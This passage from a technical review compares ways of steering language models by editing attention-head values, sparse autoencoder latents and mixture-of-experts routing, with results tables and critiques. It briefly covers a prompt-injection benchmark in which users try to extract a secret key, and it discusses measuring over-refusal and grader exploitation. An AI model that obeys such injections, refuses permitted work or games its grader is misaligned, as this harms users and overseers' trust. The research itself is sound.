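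Trying a weak version of an intervention may be a better guide to whether it will work than knowing where the model represents the relevant information. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) reports that the model's response to a weak version was the best predictor of whether an intervention would work, while knowing where the model represents facts and reasoning added little. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), steering one model's expressed emotion at the layer where a probe read it best had no more effect than adding a random direction.

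### How Distributed Sparse Interventions works

In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) select components by their estimated effect on the right answer. Their method, DSI, changes individual values in the outputs of attention heads. The paper calls these values neurons, but they are not the feed-forward neurons that SPARCOM selects. In the models the paper uses, each head produces 128 or 256 values, which the model multiplies by trained weights before adding the result to the residual stream. Each value therefore has its own fixed output vector, as a feed-forward neuron does.

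For each task, the team prepared 100 prompts with ten worked examples and 100 with none. A prompt without examples contains only an input, such as the word "loved", and a blank for the answer. Nothing in it tells the model to translate the word into French. The method first computes how much each head value $a_i$ changes, on average, at the last token when the examples are present:

$$d_i=\operatorname{mean}(a_i\mid\text{ten examples})-\operatorname{mean}(a_i\mid\text{no examples})$$

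It then estimates what adding this difference would do to the output:

$$e_i=g_i\,d_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the right answer's logit with respect to $a_i$, averaged over the prompts without examples. The logit is the score that the model converts into a probability. If a head value rises by 2 when the examples are present but has a gradient of 0.01, its estimated effect is 0.02. A head value that rises by only 0.5 but has a gradient of 0.4 has an estimated effect of 0.2, ten times as large. A value that is equally active with and without examples has an estimated effect of zero, however active it is.

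Ordinary gradients in deep networks can be unstable, so the team changed how the method computes them. For example, the method treats the scaling factor in each normalisation step as a constant when it computes gradients. The model's own computation stays the same.

The starting set consists of the $n$ head values with the largest estimated effects. Each gets a strength $s_i$ of 1 and all others get 0, and DSI adds $s_i d_i$ to each value. It then repeatedly looks for better strengths:

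$$s^{(t)}\approx\arg\min_s L(s)\quad\text{with at most } n \text{ non-zero strengths and } s \text{ close to } s^{(t-1)}$$

The loss $L$ is the cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability compared with all other tokens. Maximising the right answer's logit instead could favour changes that raise many logits at once.

The limit on non-zero strengths keeps the set small, although its members can change from step to step. The method also limits step size because a gradient is only reliable near the point where it was computed. A search runs for up to 50 steps, and the team repeated it from ten slightly different starting points.

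Recalculating the gradients matters because changes can interact. Suppose the output is the product of two values, both equal to 1. Raising either one by 1 increases the output from 1 to 2, so the separate gains add up to 2. Raising both gives 2 × 2 = 4, a gain of 3. If the method raises one value and then recalculates, the gradient for the other has doubled to 2, and the estimated gains add up to the correct total, 1 + 2 = 3.

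### Single values and pairs

Ernst and colleagues show such effects in Llama 3.2 3B, using English-to-French translation. They ranked the head values by their unrefined first estimates and sampled single values and pairs from the top 16. They varied the strength of each change and recorded the logit of the correct French token, averaged over 100 new prompts without examples.

Some of the 16 lowered the logit, although all had a large positive estimated effect. For single values, the logit did not change in proportion to the strength. For pairs from different layers, the best result required different strengths for the two values. This small demonstration covers only one task and one model, but it shows why a ranking based on first estimates isn't enough.

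Joint effects also occur when a model reads real instructions. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo-2 models questions with a filler token in place of the instruction. They then copied in the residual stream from the last token of a real instruction, at either one or two layers. When the instruction was to say whether an animal can fly, copying layers 3 and 7 together moved the right answer much further up the model's ranking than copying either layer alone. Across all models and tasks, the joint effect was significantly greater than the sum of the separate effects.

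Bigoulaeva and colleagues mainly used the reciprocal of the right answer's rank as their score, which can exaggerate joint effects. Moving from second place to first adds 0.5 to this score, while moving from twentieth to tenth adds 0.05. But the same pattern appeared in the logits. This result and Sun and colleagues' ablation of early-layer neurons both show that testing one component at a time can miss joint effects.

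Components can also cancel each other out. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) steered single values from one attention head in Llama-2 7B Chat and tested the model on yes-or-no questions. Steering the whole head raised accuracy from 70.5% to 71.6% or 73.7%, depending on the method, while steering the best single value raised it to 74.5%. Steering four helpful values together raised it further, but adding two harmful ones lowered it. They picked the best value after testing a quarter of the head's 128 values, so part of its lead may be due to chance.

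### Results on twelve tasks

The main test of DSI used three instruction-tuned models and twelve tasks. Six tasks were abstractive, which means the answer does not appear in the input. They included naming a country's capital, putting a verb in the past tense and translating a word into French. The other six were extractive, such as picking the fruit from a list of one fruit and two animals. Each task had separate training and test examples, and an answer counted as correct if its first token was right.

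The comparison method was function vectors. These are steering vectors that average the outputs of the attention heads with the largest effects across several tasks. The table gives average accuracy in percent on prompts without examples, with the lowest and highest task scores in brackets:

| Model and task type | No change | Function vector, best layer | 64 head values, no refinement | 64 head values, DSI |
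|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, abstractive | 2 (0–6) | 57 (0–92) | 66 (27–97) | 89 (74–98) |
| Qwen3 8B, abstractive | 4 (0–12) | 33 (0–97) | 53 (9–94) | 87 (70–98) |
| Gemma 3 4B, abstractive | 1 (0–3) | not tested | 72 (57–100) | 86 (70–100) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, extractive | 28 (14–52) | 63 (36–97) | 73 (26–99) | 98 (95–100) |
| Qwen3 8B, extractive | 3 (1–7) | 43 (17–88) | 65 (35–100) | 98 (97–100) |
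| Gemma 3 4B, extractive | 12 (3–27) | not tested | 74 (35–100) | 96 (94–99) |

The 64 head values make up 0.04% to 0.09% of the total, depending on the model. In many tasks, 4 to 32 were enough, and DSI often matched the accuracy of a prompt with ten worked examples. Refinement raised the averages by 14 to 34 points. The unrefined version also used a tuned strength, but it was the same for all 64 values.

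DSI did worst on the abstractive tasks, where its lowest score was 70%. Changing thousands of values didn't fix this. In Qwen3, the lowest score was 70% with 64 values changed and 67% with 4,096.

DSI needed about 64 values to work well when restricted to a single layer a third of the way up the model. With fewer values, spreading the changes over several layers worked clearly better.

The comparison with function vectors favours DSI because DSI optimised its changes for each task using training prompts with known answers, whereas function vectors use averages and the same heads for every task. The difference in accuracy may therefore come from the optimisation as much as from the choice of a few values. A steering vector optimised on the same prompts would be a fairer baseline.

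### Steering longer answers

A second experiment suggests that the advantage over whole-layer steering shrinks against stronger competing methods. Ernst and colleagues applied DSI to AxBench, a benchmark that tests whether steering can bring a given concept, such as musical instruments, into answers to ordinary requests. They used 500 concepts for each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. This time, DSI added its changes at every token except a special first one.

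A language model graded how strongly the concept appeared in the answer, how well the answer followed the request and how fluent it was. AxBench combines the three grades into one score, which is zero if any of them is zero. DSI performed about as well as recent methods that steer a whole layer. Using about 1,000 head values worked as well as using the full budget of 2,304 or 3,584, but smaller sets performed somewhat worse.

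This is the closest the study comes to measuring side effects, because an answer that ignores the request or reads badly gets a lower score. But a combined score doesn't show how much of the damage was to instruction following. The twelve-task experiment measured only accuracy on the task that DSI was meant to switch on, so it can't show whether the same changes harm other abilities.

Many of the selected values were shared across concepts. The team compared the sets of 256 head values for 150 concepts that DSI steered successfully in the larger Gemma model. 81 values appeared in more than 80% of the sets, so they made up at least a quarter of a typical set. The remaining values carried some information about the concept, since related concepts tended to have more similar sets.

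### Switching on a task or following an instruction better

DSI is good evidence that changing a few internal values can make a model carry out a task. However, the unchanged models scored so low mainly because their prompts didn't specify the task. A model given only "loved" and a blank has no instruction to follow, so failing to answer in French doesn't show that it follows instructions poorly. DSI supplies the missing information, much as fixing the German neurons did when a translation prompt left out the target language.

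Ernst and colleagues did not compare DSI with a plain instruction such as "Translate this word into French", which would probably be enough for an instruction-tuned model to do many of these tasks well. They also did not test whether DSI helps when the prompt already contains the instruction.

The head values don't overlap with the neurons that Zhang and colleagues selected, because the two methods search different parts of the network. Researchers could extend DSI to feed-forward neurons, but DSI would probably select a different set than SPARCOM does, because it ignores any neuron whose activation is the same with and without the task examples.

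Measuring activity can still be useful if the comparison is more informative. Feng and colleagues choose values that are consistently higher, or consistently lower, for good responses than for bad ones, a comparison SPARCOM does not make. They report better results than methods that steer whole heads or layers, while changing at most 100 values.

The success of DSI also doesn't prove that its 64 values are where the model normally performs the task. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-tuned model, more truthful by changing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With simple steering vectors, heads chosen by a probe worked much better than random ones. When they optimised the changes, random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones. They also tested 24 heads individually and found five where optimised changes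 to that head alone were as effective as training across all the heads.

Ernst and colleagues don't report a test in which they optimised the strengths of random head values in the same way, so their results don't show how much the choice of values matters once the strengths are right. This may not matter to someone who only wants a model to do the task, but it matters for the claim that a few particular components are responsible.

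Constraint compliance would be a harder test than the twelve tasks, because many constraints apply to the whole answer. The tasks required changes at only one token and were scored only on the first token of the answer. In the AxBench experiment, DSI added the same amount to each value at every token. Ernst and colleagues suggest combining DSI with strengths that vary by token. Varying the strength this way greatly improved compliance when Heyman and Vandeputte steered whole layers.

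## Editing sparse autoencoder latents

A single neuron tends to serve several functions, and a steering vector, which shifts a whole layer's activations along one direction, may also mix several. A sparse autoencoder learns many directions from a layer's activations, each ideally with one recognisable meaning. Researchers have used these directions to make models follow instructions, in one case raising compliance with a rule from 34% to 86%.

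### How an autoencoder breaks up an activation

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of one layer of a finished model. Given an activation vector $x$, it computes

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first formula is the encoder. It turns $x$ into a much longer vector $z$, whose entries are the latents. A layer with 4,096 values might have 65,536 of them. The function $\sigma$ never gives a negative result. The second formula is the decoder, which tries to rebuild $x$ from the latents. Training adjusts the weights and the offsets $b$ to minimise

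$$L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\beta\,\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' values, which penalises descriptions that use many latents, and $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. To keep both terms low, the autoencoder must describe each activation with a few latents. Many latents therefore represent patterns that recur in text, such as words for languages or references to JSON.

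Each latent $j$ has its own column $d_j$ in the decoder matrix, which is the direction it contributes to the layer. To edit a latent, an experimenter replaces its value $z_j$ with a new value $z'_j$ and runs the decoder. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also add back the part of $x$ that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Everything except the edit then cancels:

$$x'=\hat x(z')+\big(x-\hat x(z)\big)=x+(z'_j-z_j)\,d_j$$

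If the experimenter raises the latent's value from 2 to 5, the layer's activation moves by $3d_j$. Editing a latent therefore adds a steering vector whose direction comes from the autoencoder instead of from a comparison of prompts.

Some papers call latents "neurons", which can be confusing. A latent exists only in the autoencoder, which the model doesn't need in order to run. Many neurons and attention heads in earlier layers may have contributed to the direction that one latent detects, and editing the latent leaves their activations for that token unchanged. Experiments on latents can therefore show whether a few well-chosen directions are enough to improve instruction following, but not that changing the neurons Zhang and colleagues selected would help.

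### Latents that switch on when an instruction appears

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAIF*, looked for latents that respond to an instruction however someone words it. They took texts from XNLI, the inference dataset, and prepared 800 pairs of prompts for each instruction, one with the instruction and one without. They phrased each instruction in six ways, three in English and one each in Chinese, German and Japanese, because a vector built from a single phrasing barely worked for others. The score of a latent is the share of pairs in which the instruction switches it on:

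$$C_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,z_{i,j}^{\text{with}}>0\ \text{ and }\ z_{i,j}^{\text{without}}=0\,\big]$$

This is more selective than SPARCOM's rule, since a latent that is active on every text scores zero. He and colleagues kept the 15 highest-scoring latents and added each one's decoder direction, multiplied by its average value when active, to the last layer. In the steering tests, the prompt contained only a text, so the instruction had to come from the added vector.

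The experiments tested five instructions on two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Three asked for a translation (into French, Chinese or English), one for a summary, and one for an answer that included a keyword. GPT-4o-mini graded every answer five times, and the majority grade was used. Strict accuracy counts only answers that follow the instruction completely, while loose accuracy also counts answers that contain words from the instruction without fully following it.

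He et al. report strict accuracy above 30% across tasks, but their detailed figures for French translation in the smaller Gemma show only 23% strict and 64% loose accuracy, compared with 75%, apparently for the written instruction. They describe loose accuracy as nearly on par with prompting, which is generous. One answer counted as a loose success began with "French Translation:" and went on in English about how the translation needed rewriting, which would be useless to someone who asked for a translation.

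The choice of layer probably explains such answers. After the last layer, the model only rescales that layer's output and converts it into token scores, so adding a fixed vector there works much like adding a bonus to the scores of certain tokens. The second-ranked latent for French translation promotes "French", "France" and "Paris". A bonus for those words makes a model write about French, much as activating the German neurons made XGLM write "Deutsch". Steering one layer earlier reduced loose accuracy to 33%, and steering even earlier layers produced repetitive text.

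Accuracy also depended on the number of latents. Using only the top latent gave zero accuracy, as did using only another latent that responds strongly to text about translation. Accuracy stayed near zero with fewer than five latents, rose at around ten, peaked at 15 and then fell as more were added, up to 30. He and colleagues conclude that an instruction consists of several concepts. They may be right, but each added latent also strengthens the overall intervention, and the experiment didn't control for this. A single latent at a greater strength might have done better.

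### Stories that obey and stories that don't

A latent that responds to an instruction may not indicate whether the model obeys it. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Sparse Activation Editing for Reliable Instruction Following in Narratives* by comparing texts that follow an instruction and texts that don't. Their method, Concise-SAE, edits latents, though the abstract calls them "instruction-relevant neurons".

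The method starts from an instruction such as "a realistic story without supernatural elements". A language model rewrites existing stories in two versions, one that follows the instruction and one that violates it. This requires no human labeling, but the two versions can differ in many irrelevant ways, such as names or sentence length.

To reduce this noise, the method appends a keyword that sums up the instruction, such as "realistic", to the end of each story. Attention lets the last token draw on everything before it, so the activation at the keyword should reflect how the whole story relates to realism. The autoencoder encodes only this activation. For each latent $j$, the method then computes

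$$\Delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\big[z_{i,j}^{\text{obeys}}>\tau\big]-\big[z_{i,j}^{\text{violates}}>\tau\big]\Big)$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. A latent that passes it in 80% of the obedient stories and 10% of the others scores 0.7. A latent that passes it equally often in both scores zero. The method takes the 15 latents with the highest scores, which support the instruction, and the 15 with the lowest, which oppose it.

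Zhao and colleagues found that the decoder directions of the supporting and opposing latents were close to perpendicular, so each group offers a separate way to influence the model. If the directions were opposite, raising one group would be the same as lowering the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, editing only the supporting latents raised compliance from 34.0% to 76.7%, editing only the opposing ones raised it to 78.9%, and editing both raised it to 86.0%.

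The last step is to find a strength for each of the 30 latents. The model answers a fixed batch of prompts with a trial set of strengths $\lambda$ and then grades its own answers:

$$R(\lambda)=r_{\text{obeys}}-r_{\text{refuses}}+r_{\text{quality}}$$

Obedience and refusal are each scored 0 or 1, and quality ranges from 0 to 1. An obedient answer of quality 0.9 scores 1.9. A refusal that breaks no rule and has a quality of 0.5 scores only 0.5, so the search is unlikely to settle on strengths that make the model refuse everything.

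Trying every combination of 30 strengths is impossible, so the method uses Bayesian optimisation. It tests ten random sets of strengths and fits a Gaussian process to the results, a statistical model that predicts the reward of untried strengths and how uncertain each prediction is. It then tries the set with the largest expected improvement over the best reward so far:

$$\mathrm{EI}(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\;R(\lambda)-R_{\text{best}}\big)\big]$$

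A set can have a large expected improvement because its predicted reward is high or because the prediction is very uncertain. The method adds each new result to the statistical model and repeats until the search converges. Adding each latent's average value without this optimisation gave 77.3% compliance in Llama, 84.7% in Gemma 2 9B and 21.0% in Gemma 2 2B. Optimisation raised these to 86.0%, 88.7% and 53.3%, with the largest gain in Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model.

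### Results on FreeInstruct

Zhao and colleagues built FreeInstruct, a benchmark of 1,212 examples. Each has a story of about 78 words, a request that would introduce something unrealistic, and a normal request about the same story. In one example, a detective is stuck on a locked-room murder, and the user writes that the detective used precognition to see the crime. A good answer continues the story without accepting the precognition. The edited Llama had the detective study the ink stains on the victim's hand instead.

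The table compares the unedited models with Concise-SAE, SAIF and in-context vectors, an earlier method that adds a steering vector to every layer. The benchmark uses the response rate, the share of answers that aren't refusals, to detect overcautious models.

| Model | Method | Compliance | Response rate | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No control | 0.340 | 1.000 | 0.910 |
| | SAIF | 0.600 | 0.580 | 0.853 |
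| | In-context vectors | 0.787 | 0.889 | 0.852 |
| | Concise-SAE | 0.860 | 0.946 | 0.932 |
| Gemma 2 2B | No control | 0.227 | 1.000 | 0.902 |
| | SAIF | 0.227 | 1.000 | 0.890 |
| | In-context vectors | 0.207 | 0.953 | 0.541 |
| | Concise-SAE | 0.533 | 1.000 | 0.857 |
| Gemma 2 9B | No control | 0.307 | 0.993 | 0.912 |
| | SAIF | 0.553 | 1.000 | 0.927 |
| | In-context vectors | 0.700 | 0.987 | 0.902 |
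| | Concise-SAE | 0.887 | 1.000 | 0.947 |

Concise-SAE had the highest compliance in all three models, with modest drawbacks. Llama answered about 5% fewer requests, and quality fell from 0.902 to 0.857 in the smaller Gemma, so the abstract's claim that quality doesn't suffer isn't true of every model. The quality score averages GPT-4o's ratings of each answer's language and of how well it followed the prompt, including whether it stayed realistic, so an answer can score higher simply by complying. When Zhao and colleagues made the edits stronger than the optimised values, the text became evasive, repetitive or incoherent, which are the usual signs of oversteering.

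### Doubts about the size of the gain

It isn't clear what "No Control" means. The paper lists direct prompting, in which the model receives the instruction in words, as a baseline. The results have a "No Control" row but no direct prompting row, and the paper never equates the two. If the unedited models never saw the rule about realism, they had no instruction to resist the user's request, and the gain from 34% to 86% mostly reflects the effect of having an instruction at all. If they did see it, Concise-SAE made models follow a rule they had been ignoring, which would be far more impressive.

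A second benchmark is probably a better guide to what Concise-SAE adds to a written instruction. It tests prompt injection, where a user tries to make the model break a rule in its prompt, such as not to reveal a secret key. The test only makes sense if the unedited model is also given the rule. Concise-SAE raised compliance from 78.1% to 87.6% in Llama, from 57.8% to 74.9% in the smaller Gemma and from 80.9% to 92.0% in the larger one, gains of about 10 to 17 points.

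Zhao and colleagues don't state how many FreeInstruct examples they tested. All 18 compliance rates in their main comparison correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 150, so the test set probably had 150 examples, about an eighth of the benchmark. With 150 examples, a score of 86% has a margin of error of about six points. The increase from 34% to 86% is far too large to be chance, but the lead over in-context vectors in Llama is less certain because it is a difference of 11 answers.

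GPT-4o also judged which answers complied, but it was prompted to check only whether an answer was realistic and free of magic, so an answer that met those criteria but ignored the user altogether would pass. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such a judge may introduce bias, and they report no comparison with human ratings. However, a different model graded answers during the optimisation, so the results can't be due simply to edits that exploited that model's errors.

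The most awkward result for the method comes from one of its own ablations. To test the choice of the keyword, the team also selected latents from the activations at other tokens, including the special token that marks the start of the text. That token comes before the story and can't draw on anything after it, so its activation is the same for the obedient and disobedient versions. This makes $\Delta_j$ zero for every latent and the selection arbitrary. Compliance was still 88.0% in Gemma 2 9B, one answer out of 150 below the full method, and 78.0% in Llama. It collapsed only in Gemma 2 2B, to 16.7%.

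So in the two larger models, most of the gain apparently didn't depend on finding latents tied to the instruction. Optimising the strengths may make almost any 30 latents useful, as Wang and Veitch found for random attention heads. The gain may also come from the optional final step, in which the model rewrites its first answer to improve fluency. Zhao and colleagues don't report whether the scored answers went through this step. A run with random latents and one with only the rewriting step would separate these explanations.

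The autoencoder may also limit the method. Zhao and colleagues used one trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but the code Chacioc published as *Concise-SAE* runs the instruction-tuned version. *Breaking the Block* (2026) reports that training an autoencoder to suit an instruction-tuned model gives more interpretable latents. In Llama 3.2 3B, 21.1% of these latents reached the top range for interpretability, compared with 7.0% and 10.2% for the usual training methods.

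### Latents that detect and latents that act

A more general weakness of selecting latents by what activates them is that the selected latents may mainly detect something in the input rather than influence the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes these two kinds of latent. For each latent, it lists the 20 tokens that the latent's decoder direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are also on this list.

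For the output score, they raise the latent sharply while the model reads a neutral opening, "In my experience,". They then take the most highly ranked token from the list and compute

$$P=\Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

where $r$ is that token's rank among all $|V|$ tokens in the vocabulary and $p$ is its probability. The score is the increase in $P$ over the unedited model. It requires one run per latent and no examples of the concept.

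Two latents from Gemma 2 2B show the difference between input and output scores. One in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is practically zero. Raising its activation moderately did nothing useful, and raising it further made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". Another, in layer 22, promotes "hair" and has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. With its activation raised by a suitable amount, the model continued a sentence about seeing someone by describing a girl whose hair was a mess. In a sample of 100 latents per layer, high input scores were typical of the early layers and high output scores of the late ones, and few latents had both.

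Many of the early-layer neurons that SPARCOM selects may be detectors of this kind. Amplifying a detector strengthens the signal that something is present in the input, but doesn't necessarily make the model act on it.

Arad and colleagues were responding to AxBench, a concept-steering benchmark, which had found autoencoders worse than much simpler methods. On its scale from 0 to 2, latents in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B scored 0.191. Steering with the average difference between activations with and without a concept scored 0.322, LoRA training 0.602 and a plain prompt 1.075. Arad and colleagues kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 and reached 0.546.

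They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but part of it didn't come from selection. Their run without a filter scored 0.293, so the filter less than doubled the score. In layer 31, it raised the score from 0.387 to 0.470. The filter also drops concepts whose latents do badly, while the other methods' figures cover all concepts. Someone who needs a latent for a particular instruction can't switch to an easier instruction if that latent fails.

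### Whether latents beat simpler methods

Jørgensen and Hansen blamed the poor AxBench results on wrong labels. AxBench chose latents by descriptions that a language model wrote after looking at text that activates them. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, which users had tagged by topic. For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, the same kind of frequency as SPARCOM's. They then checked how well this frequency predicted a tag, which favours latents active on most posts with the tag and on few others. They also filtered latents by output score and tuned each latent's strength separately.

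With latents chosen this way, steering Gemma 2 9B came close to the published LoRA score, and on several forums matched it. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the LoRA score comes from the original benchmark, which used other concepts. Prompting also did better on the new labels, perhaps because they were simpler. Autoencoders outperformed the average difference between activations but not prompting, the simplest baseline, so the claim in the paper's title that they can outperform simple baselines is only partly supported.

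Their ablation complicates the case for output scores, because leaving out that filter made only a modest difference and latents chosen by activity alone still steered better than random ones. Activity can apparently be a good basis for choosing latents if the selection compares topics and requires a close match. LAPE selects this way for languages, but SPARCOM doesn't for instructions. However, the ablation tested topics such as baseball, and a latent that detects talk of baseball can also promote it. It is less clear what a latent that detects a word limit would promote.

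*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) identifies another fault in activity rankings, including SAIF's. Autoencoders often split one concept into several similar latents, some of which rank high and others low. Adding the close neighbours of high-ranked latents to SAIF's selection improved its success rate in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.8 points. Even without them, SAIF beat an ordinary activation difference in five of the six. The tasks were changing sentiment, reducing toxicity and choosing between conflicting sources of knowledge, so the results don't show whether latents have the same advantage for instructions.

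The one direct comparison on IFEval's constraints is by Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*. Xie argued that many latents in selections like SAIF's capture punctuation and other irrelevant features, and therefore edited a single latent in Gemma 2 9B. He listed the latents most active at the end of prompts with the instruction and removed those that were also prominent without it. These are the results in percent, where the steered models didn't receive the instruction:

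| Constraint | Written instruction | Activation difference | Best single latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lower case | 80.0 | 95.6 | 92.2 |
| All capitals | 70.1 | 65.5 | 81.6 |
| JSON format | not given | 97.6 | 43.9 |

Single latents can therefore work, even though SAIF reported zero for French translation. Xie steered a layer about three-quarters of the way up the model, leaving later layers to act on the change, and changing the case of letters is simpler than translating. For JSON, though, steering the latent did worse than adding the word "JSON" to the prompt, which reached 67.1%. For instructions to include a particular word, the most active latents were almost the same with and without the instruction, so there was no latent to select. A vector averaged over a whole layer can apparently carry information that no single latent captures.

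Some of the successful latents also had puzzling descriptions. The one that produced capitals is described as representing rules and conditions in user agreements, which often contain capitalized text. A search for latents described as "capital letters" might have missed it. IFEval doesn't measure the quality of the steered answers, and Xie doesn't report it.

Xie also tested task execution, using school mathematics problems and base models that hadn't learned to reason step by step when asked. Editing one latent raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on GSM8K from 5.8% to 18.9%. Steering at a constant strength made the model repeat "Since", so he reduced the strength with each new token. But starting the answer with "Since" gave 18.4%, and including eight worked examples in the prompt gave 27.3%.

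## Changing which experts run and how much they count

In a mixture-of-experts model, an experimenter can change the router's decisions without changing any weights or neurons, so that different experts process a token or the same experts count for more. Such experiments have made models rely more on documents in the prompt, answer more science questions correctly and reason more briefly. They provide much less evidence on whether these changes help a model obey constraints on its answer.

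### Finding experts by contrast

A comparison between two opposite behaviours reveals more about what an expert is for than SPARCOM's rule, which counts every expert the router selects. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)activation*, introduced a method called SteerMoE that runs a model on pairs of prompts and computes, for each expert $i$ in each layer,

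$$\Delta_i=\frac{A_i^{(1)}}{N^{(1)}}-\frac{A_i^{(2)}}{N^{(2)}}$$

$N^{(1)}$ is the number of tokens in the first kind of prompt, and $A_i^{(1)}$ is the number of those tokens for which the router selects expert $i$. The second fraction is defined the same way for the opposite kind of prompt. An expert scores 0.30 if the router selects it for 40% of tokens in the first kind and 10% in the second, and zero if the router selects it for 90% of tokens in both.

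Fayyaz and colleagues compare the two cases with a difference rather than a ratio because a ratio can be misleading for rarely used experts. If the router picks an expert 50 times in one set of prompts and once in the other, the ratio is 50, although both counts may be tiny and partly due to chance. The difference stays small in such a case.

To find experts tied to using a supplied document, they took questions about Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD dataset and presented each one twice, once after its passage and once alone. They counted expert selections only on the question's tokens, which are identical in both versions, so the question's vocabulary can't explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues had no such control. But the SQuAD comparison also picks up any other effect of putting a passage first, such as the question's later position in the prompt. It covers only how the model reads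 the question, not how it writes the answer.

In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) made a similar comparison while models were writing. They had GPT-5.5 label each sentence or clause of a model's reasoning as one of six behaviours: planning, execution (deriving something new), restatement, recalling a fact, reflection or conclusion. For each behaviour, they subtracted each expert's overall selection rate on a dataset from its rate during that behaviour.

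In layer 12 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ten highest-scoring experts for a behaviour were fairly stable across six datasets, from mathematics and code to commonsense questions. Their average Jaccard similarity between datasets was 0.511, compared with 0.202 with shuffled labels. The team chose this layer because it showed the clearest pattern, so the figure is a best case.

The experts seem to respond to more than opening phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me check". In a later layer, the team used experts chosen on one dataset to recognise the same behaviour in another. Even after the team removed the first five tokens of each segment, the experts still recognised the behaviour with an AUC of 0.72 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). However, all the labels came from one language model, and the team reports no check against human labels.

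### Forcing an expert and adjusting its score

Once experimenters have chosen some experts, they can force the router to select or exclude them, or they can adjust their scores and let the router choose as usual. Suppose a layer has four experts and runs the best two. For some token, the router gives experts A, B, C and D scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. The softmax of the two highest scores sets the weights:

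| Change | Experts that run | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | A and B | 0.73 and 0.27 |
| Exclude A | B and C | 0.62 and 0.38 |
| Force D, just above the top score | D and A | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Force D by adding 8 to its score | D and A | 0.99 and 0.01 |
| Add 0.4 to C's score | A and B | 0.73 and 0.27 |
| Add 1 to C's score | A and C | 0.62 and 0.38 |
| Multiply B's score by 1.2 | A and B | 0.69 and 0.31 |
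| Multiply D's score by 1.2 | A and B | 0.73 and 0.27 |

SteerMoE forces an expert as shown in the third row. It converts the scores to log probabilities, which keeps the differences between them. It then sets a wanted expert's score about 0.01 above the current maximum, or an unwanted expert's score about 0.01 below the current minimum. The forced expert therefore gets about the same weight as the expert the router scored highest. Adding a large constant also guarantees selection, but it leaves the other selected expert almost no weight.

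Smaller adjustments affect only some tokens. Adding 0.4 to C's score changes nothing here because C still ranks third, but it would be enough to get C selected on a token where it was only 0.2 behind. As with neurons, multiplying a negative value by a number above 1 lowers it. Multiplying D's score of −1 by 1.2 gives −1.2, which makes the router less likely to select D.

Some models also have shared experts, which run on every token. The router doesn't select them, so neither method affects them.

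### Keeping to the supplied document

Fayyaz and colleagues tested SteerMoE on six open models. For faithfulness, they changed between 50 and 500 experts per model, mostly by excluding them. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they excluded 500 of 6,144 experts and forced none. In Mixtral, they excluded 100 of 256 and forced ten.

Three of the tests come from a benchmark called FaithEval. In one, the documents contradict each other and the model should say so. In another, the passage no longer contains the answer, and the prompt tells the model to reply "unanswerable" in that case. The third alters facts in the passage, as do CF-TriviaQA and MQuAKE. MCTest, an ordinary reading test, served as a control for general ability. The table shows the percentage of faithful answers, or of correct ones for MCTest, before and after steering:

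| Model | Documents disagree | Answer missing | Facts altered | CF-TriviaQA | MQuAKE | MCTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28 → 45 | 47 → 59 | 52 → 57 | 81 → 85 | 81 → 97 | 95 → 95 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 74 → 88 | 37 → 43 | 35 → 42 | 52 → 64 | 83 → 97 | 95 → 98 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78 → 80 | 28 → 24 | 42 → 51 | 64 → 72 | 75 → 91 | 96 → 92 |
| OLMoE | 40 → 45 | 26 → 38 | 68 → 70 | 82 → 82 | 97 → 94 | 84 → 83 |
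| Phi-3.5-MoE | 21 → 19 | 29 → 39 | 56 → 64 | 78 → 82 | 39 → 60 | 98 → 95 |
| Mixtral | 52 → 55 | 49 → 28 | 64 → 68 | 71 → 79 | 47 → 74 | 95 → 88 |

Excluding the control, faithfulness scores rose in 25 of 30 comparisons, and the average gain across all 30 was 7.2 points. The largest gain, which the paper's abstract reports, was 27 points for Mixtral on MQuAKE. The same modification lowered Mixtral's scores by 21 points on questions with a missing answer and by seven points on the control. Control scores fell in four of the six models. The paper describes the effect on general ability as minimal, which fits Qwen3 better than Mixtral.

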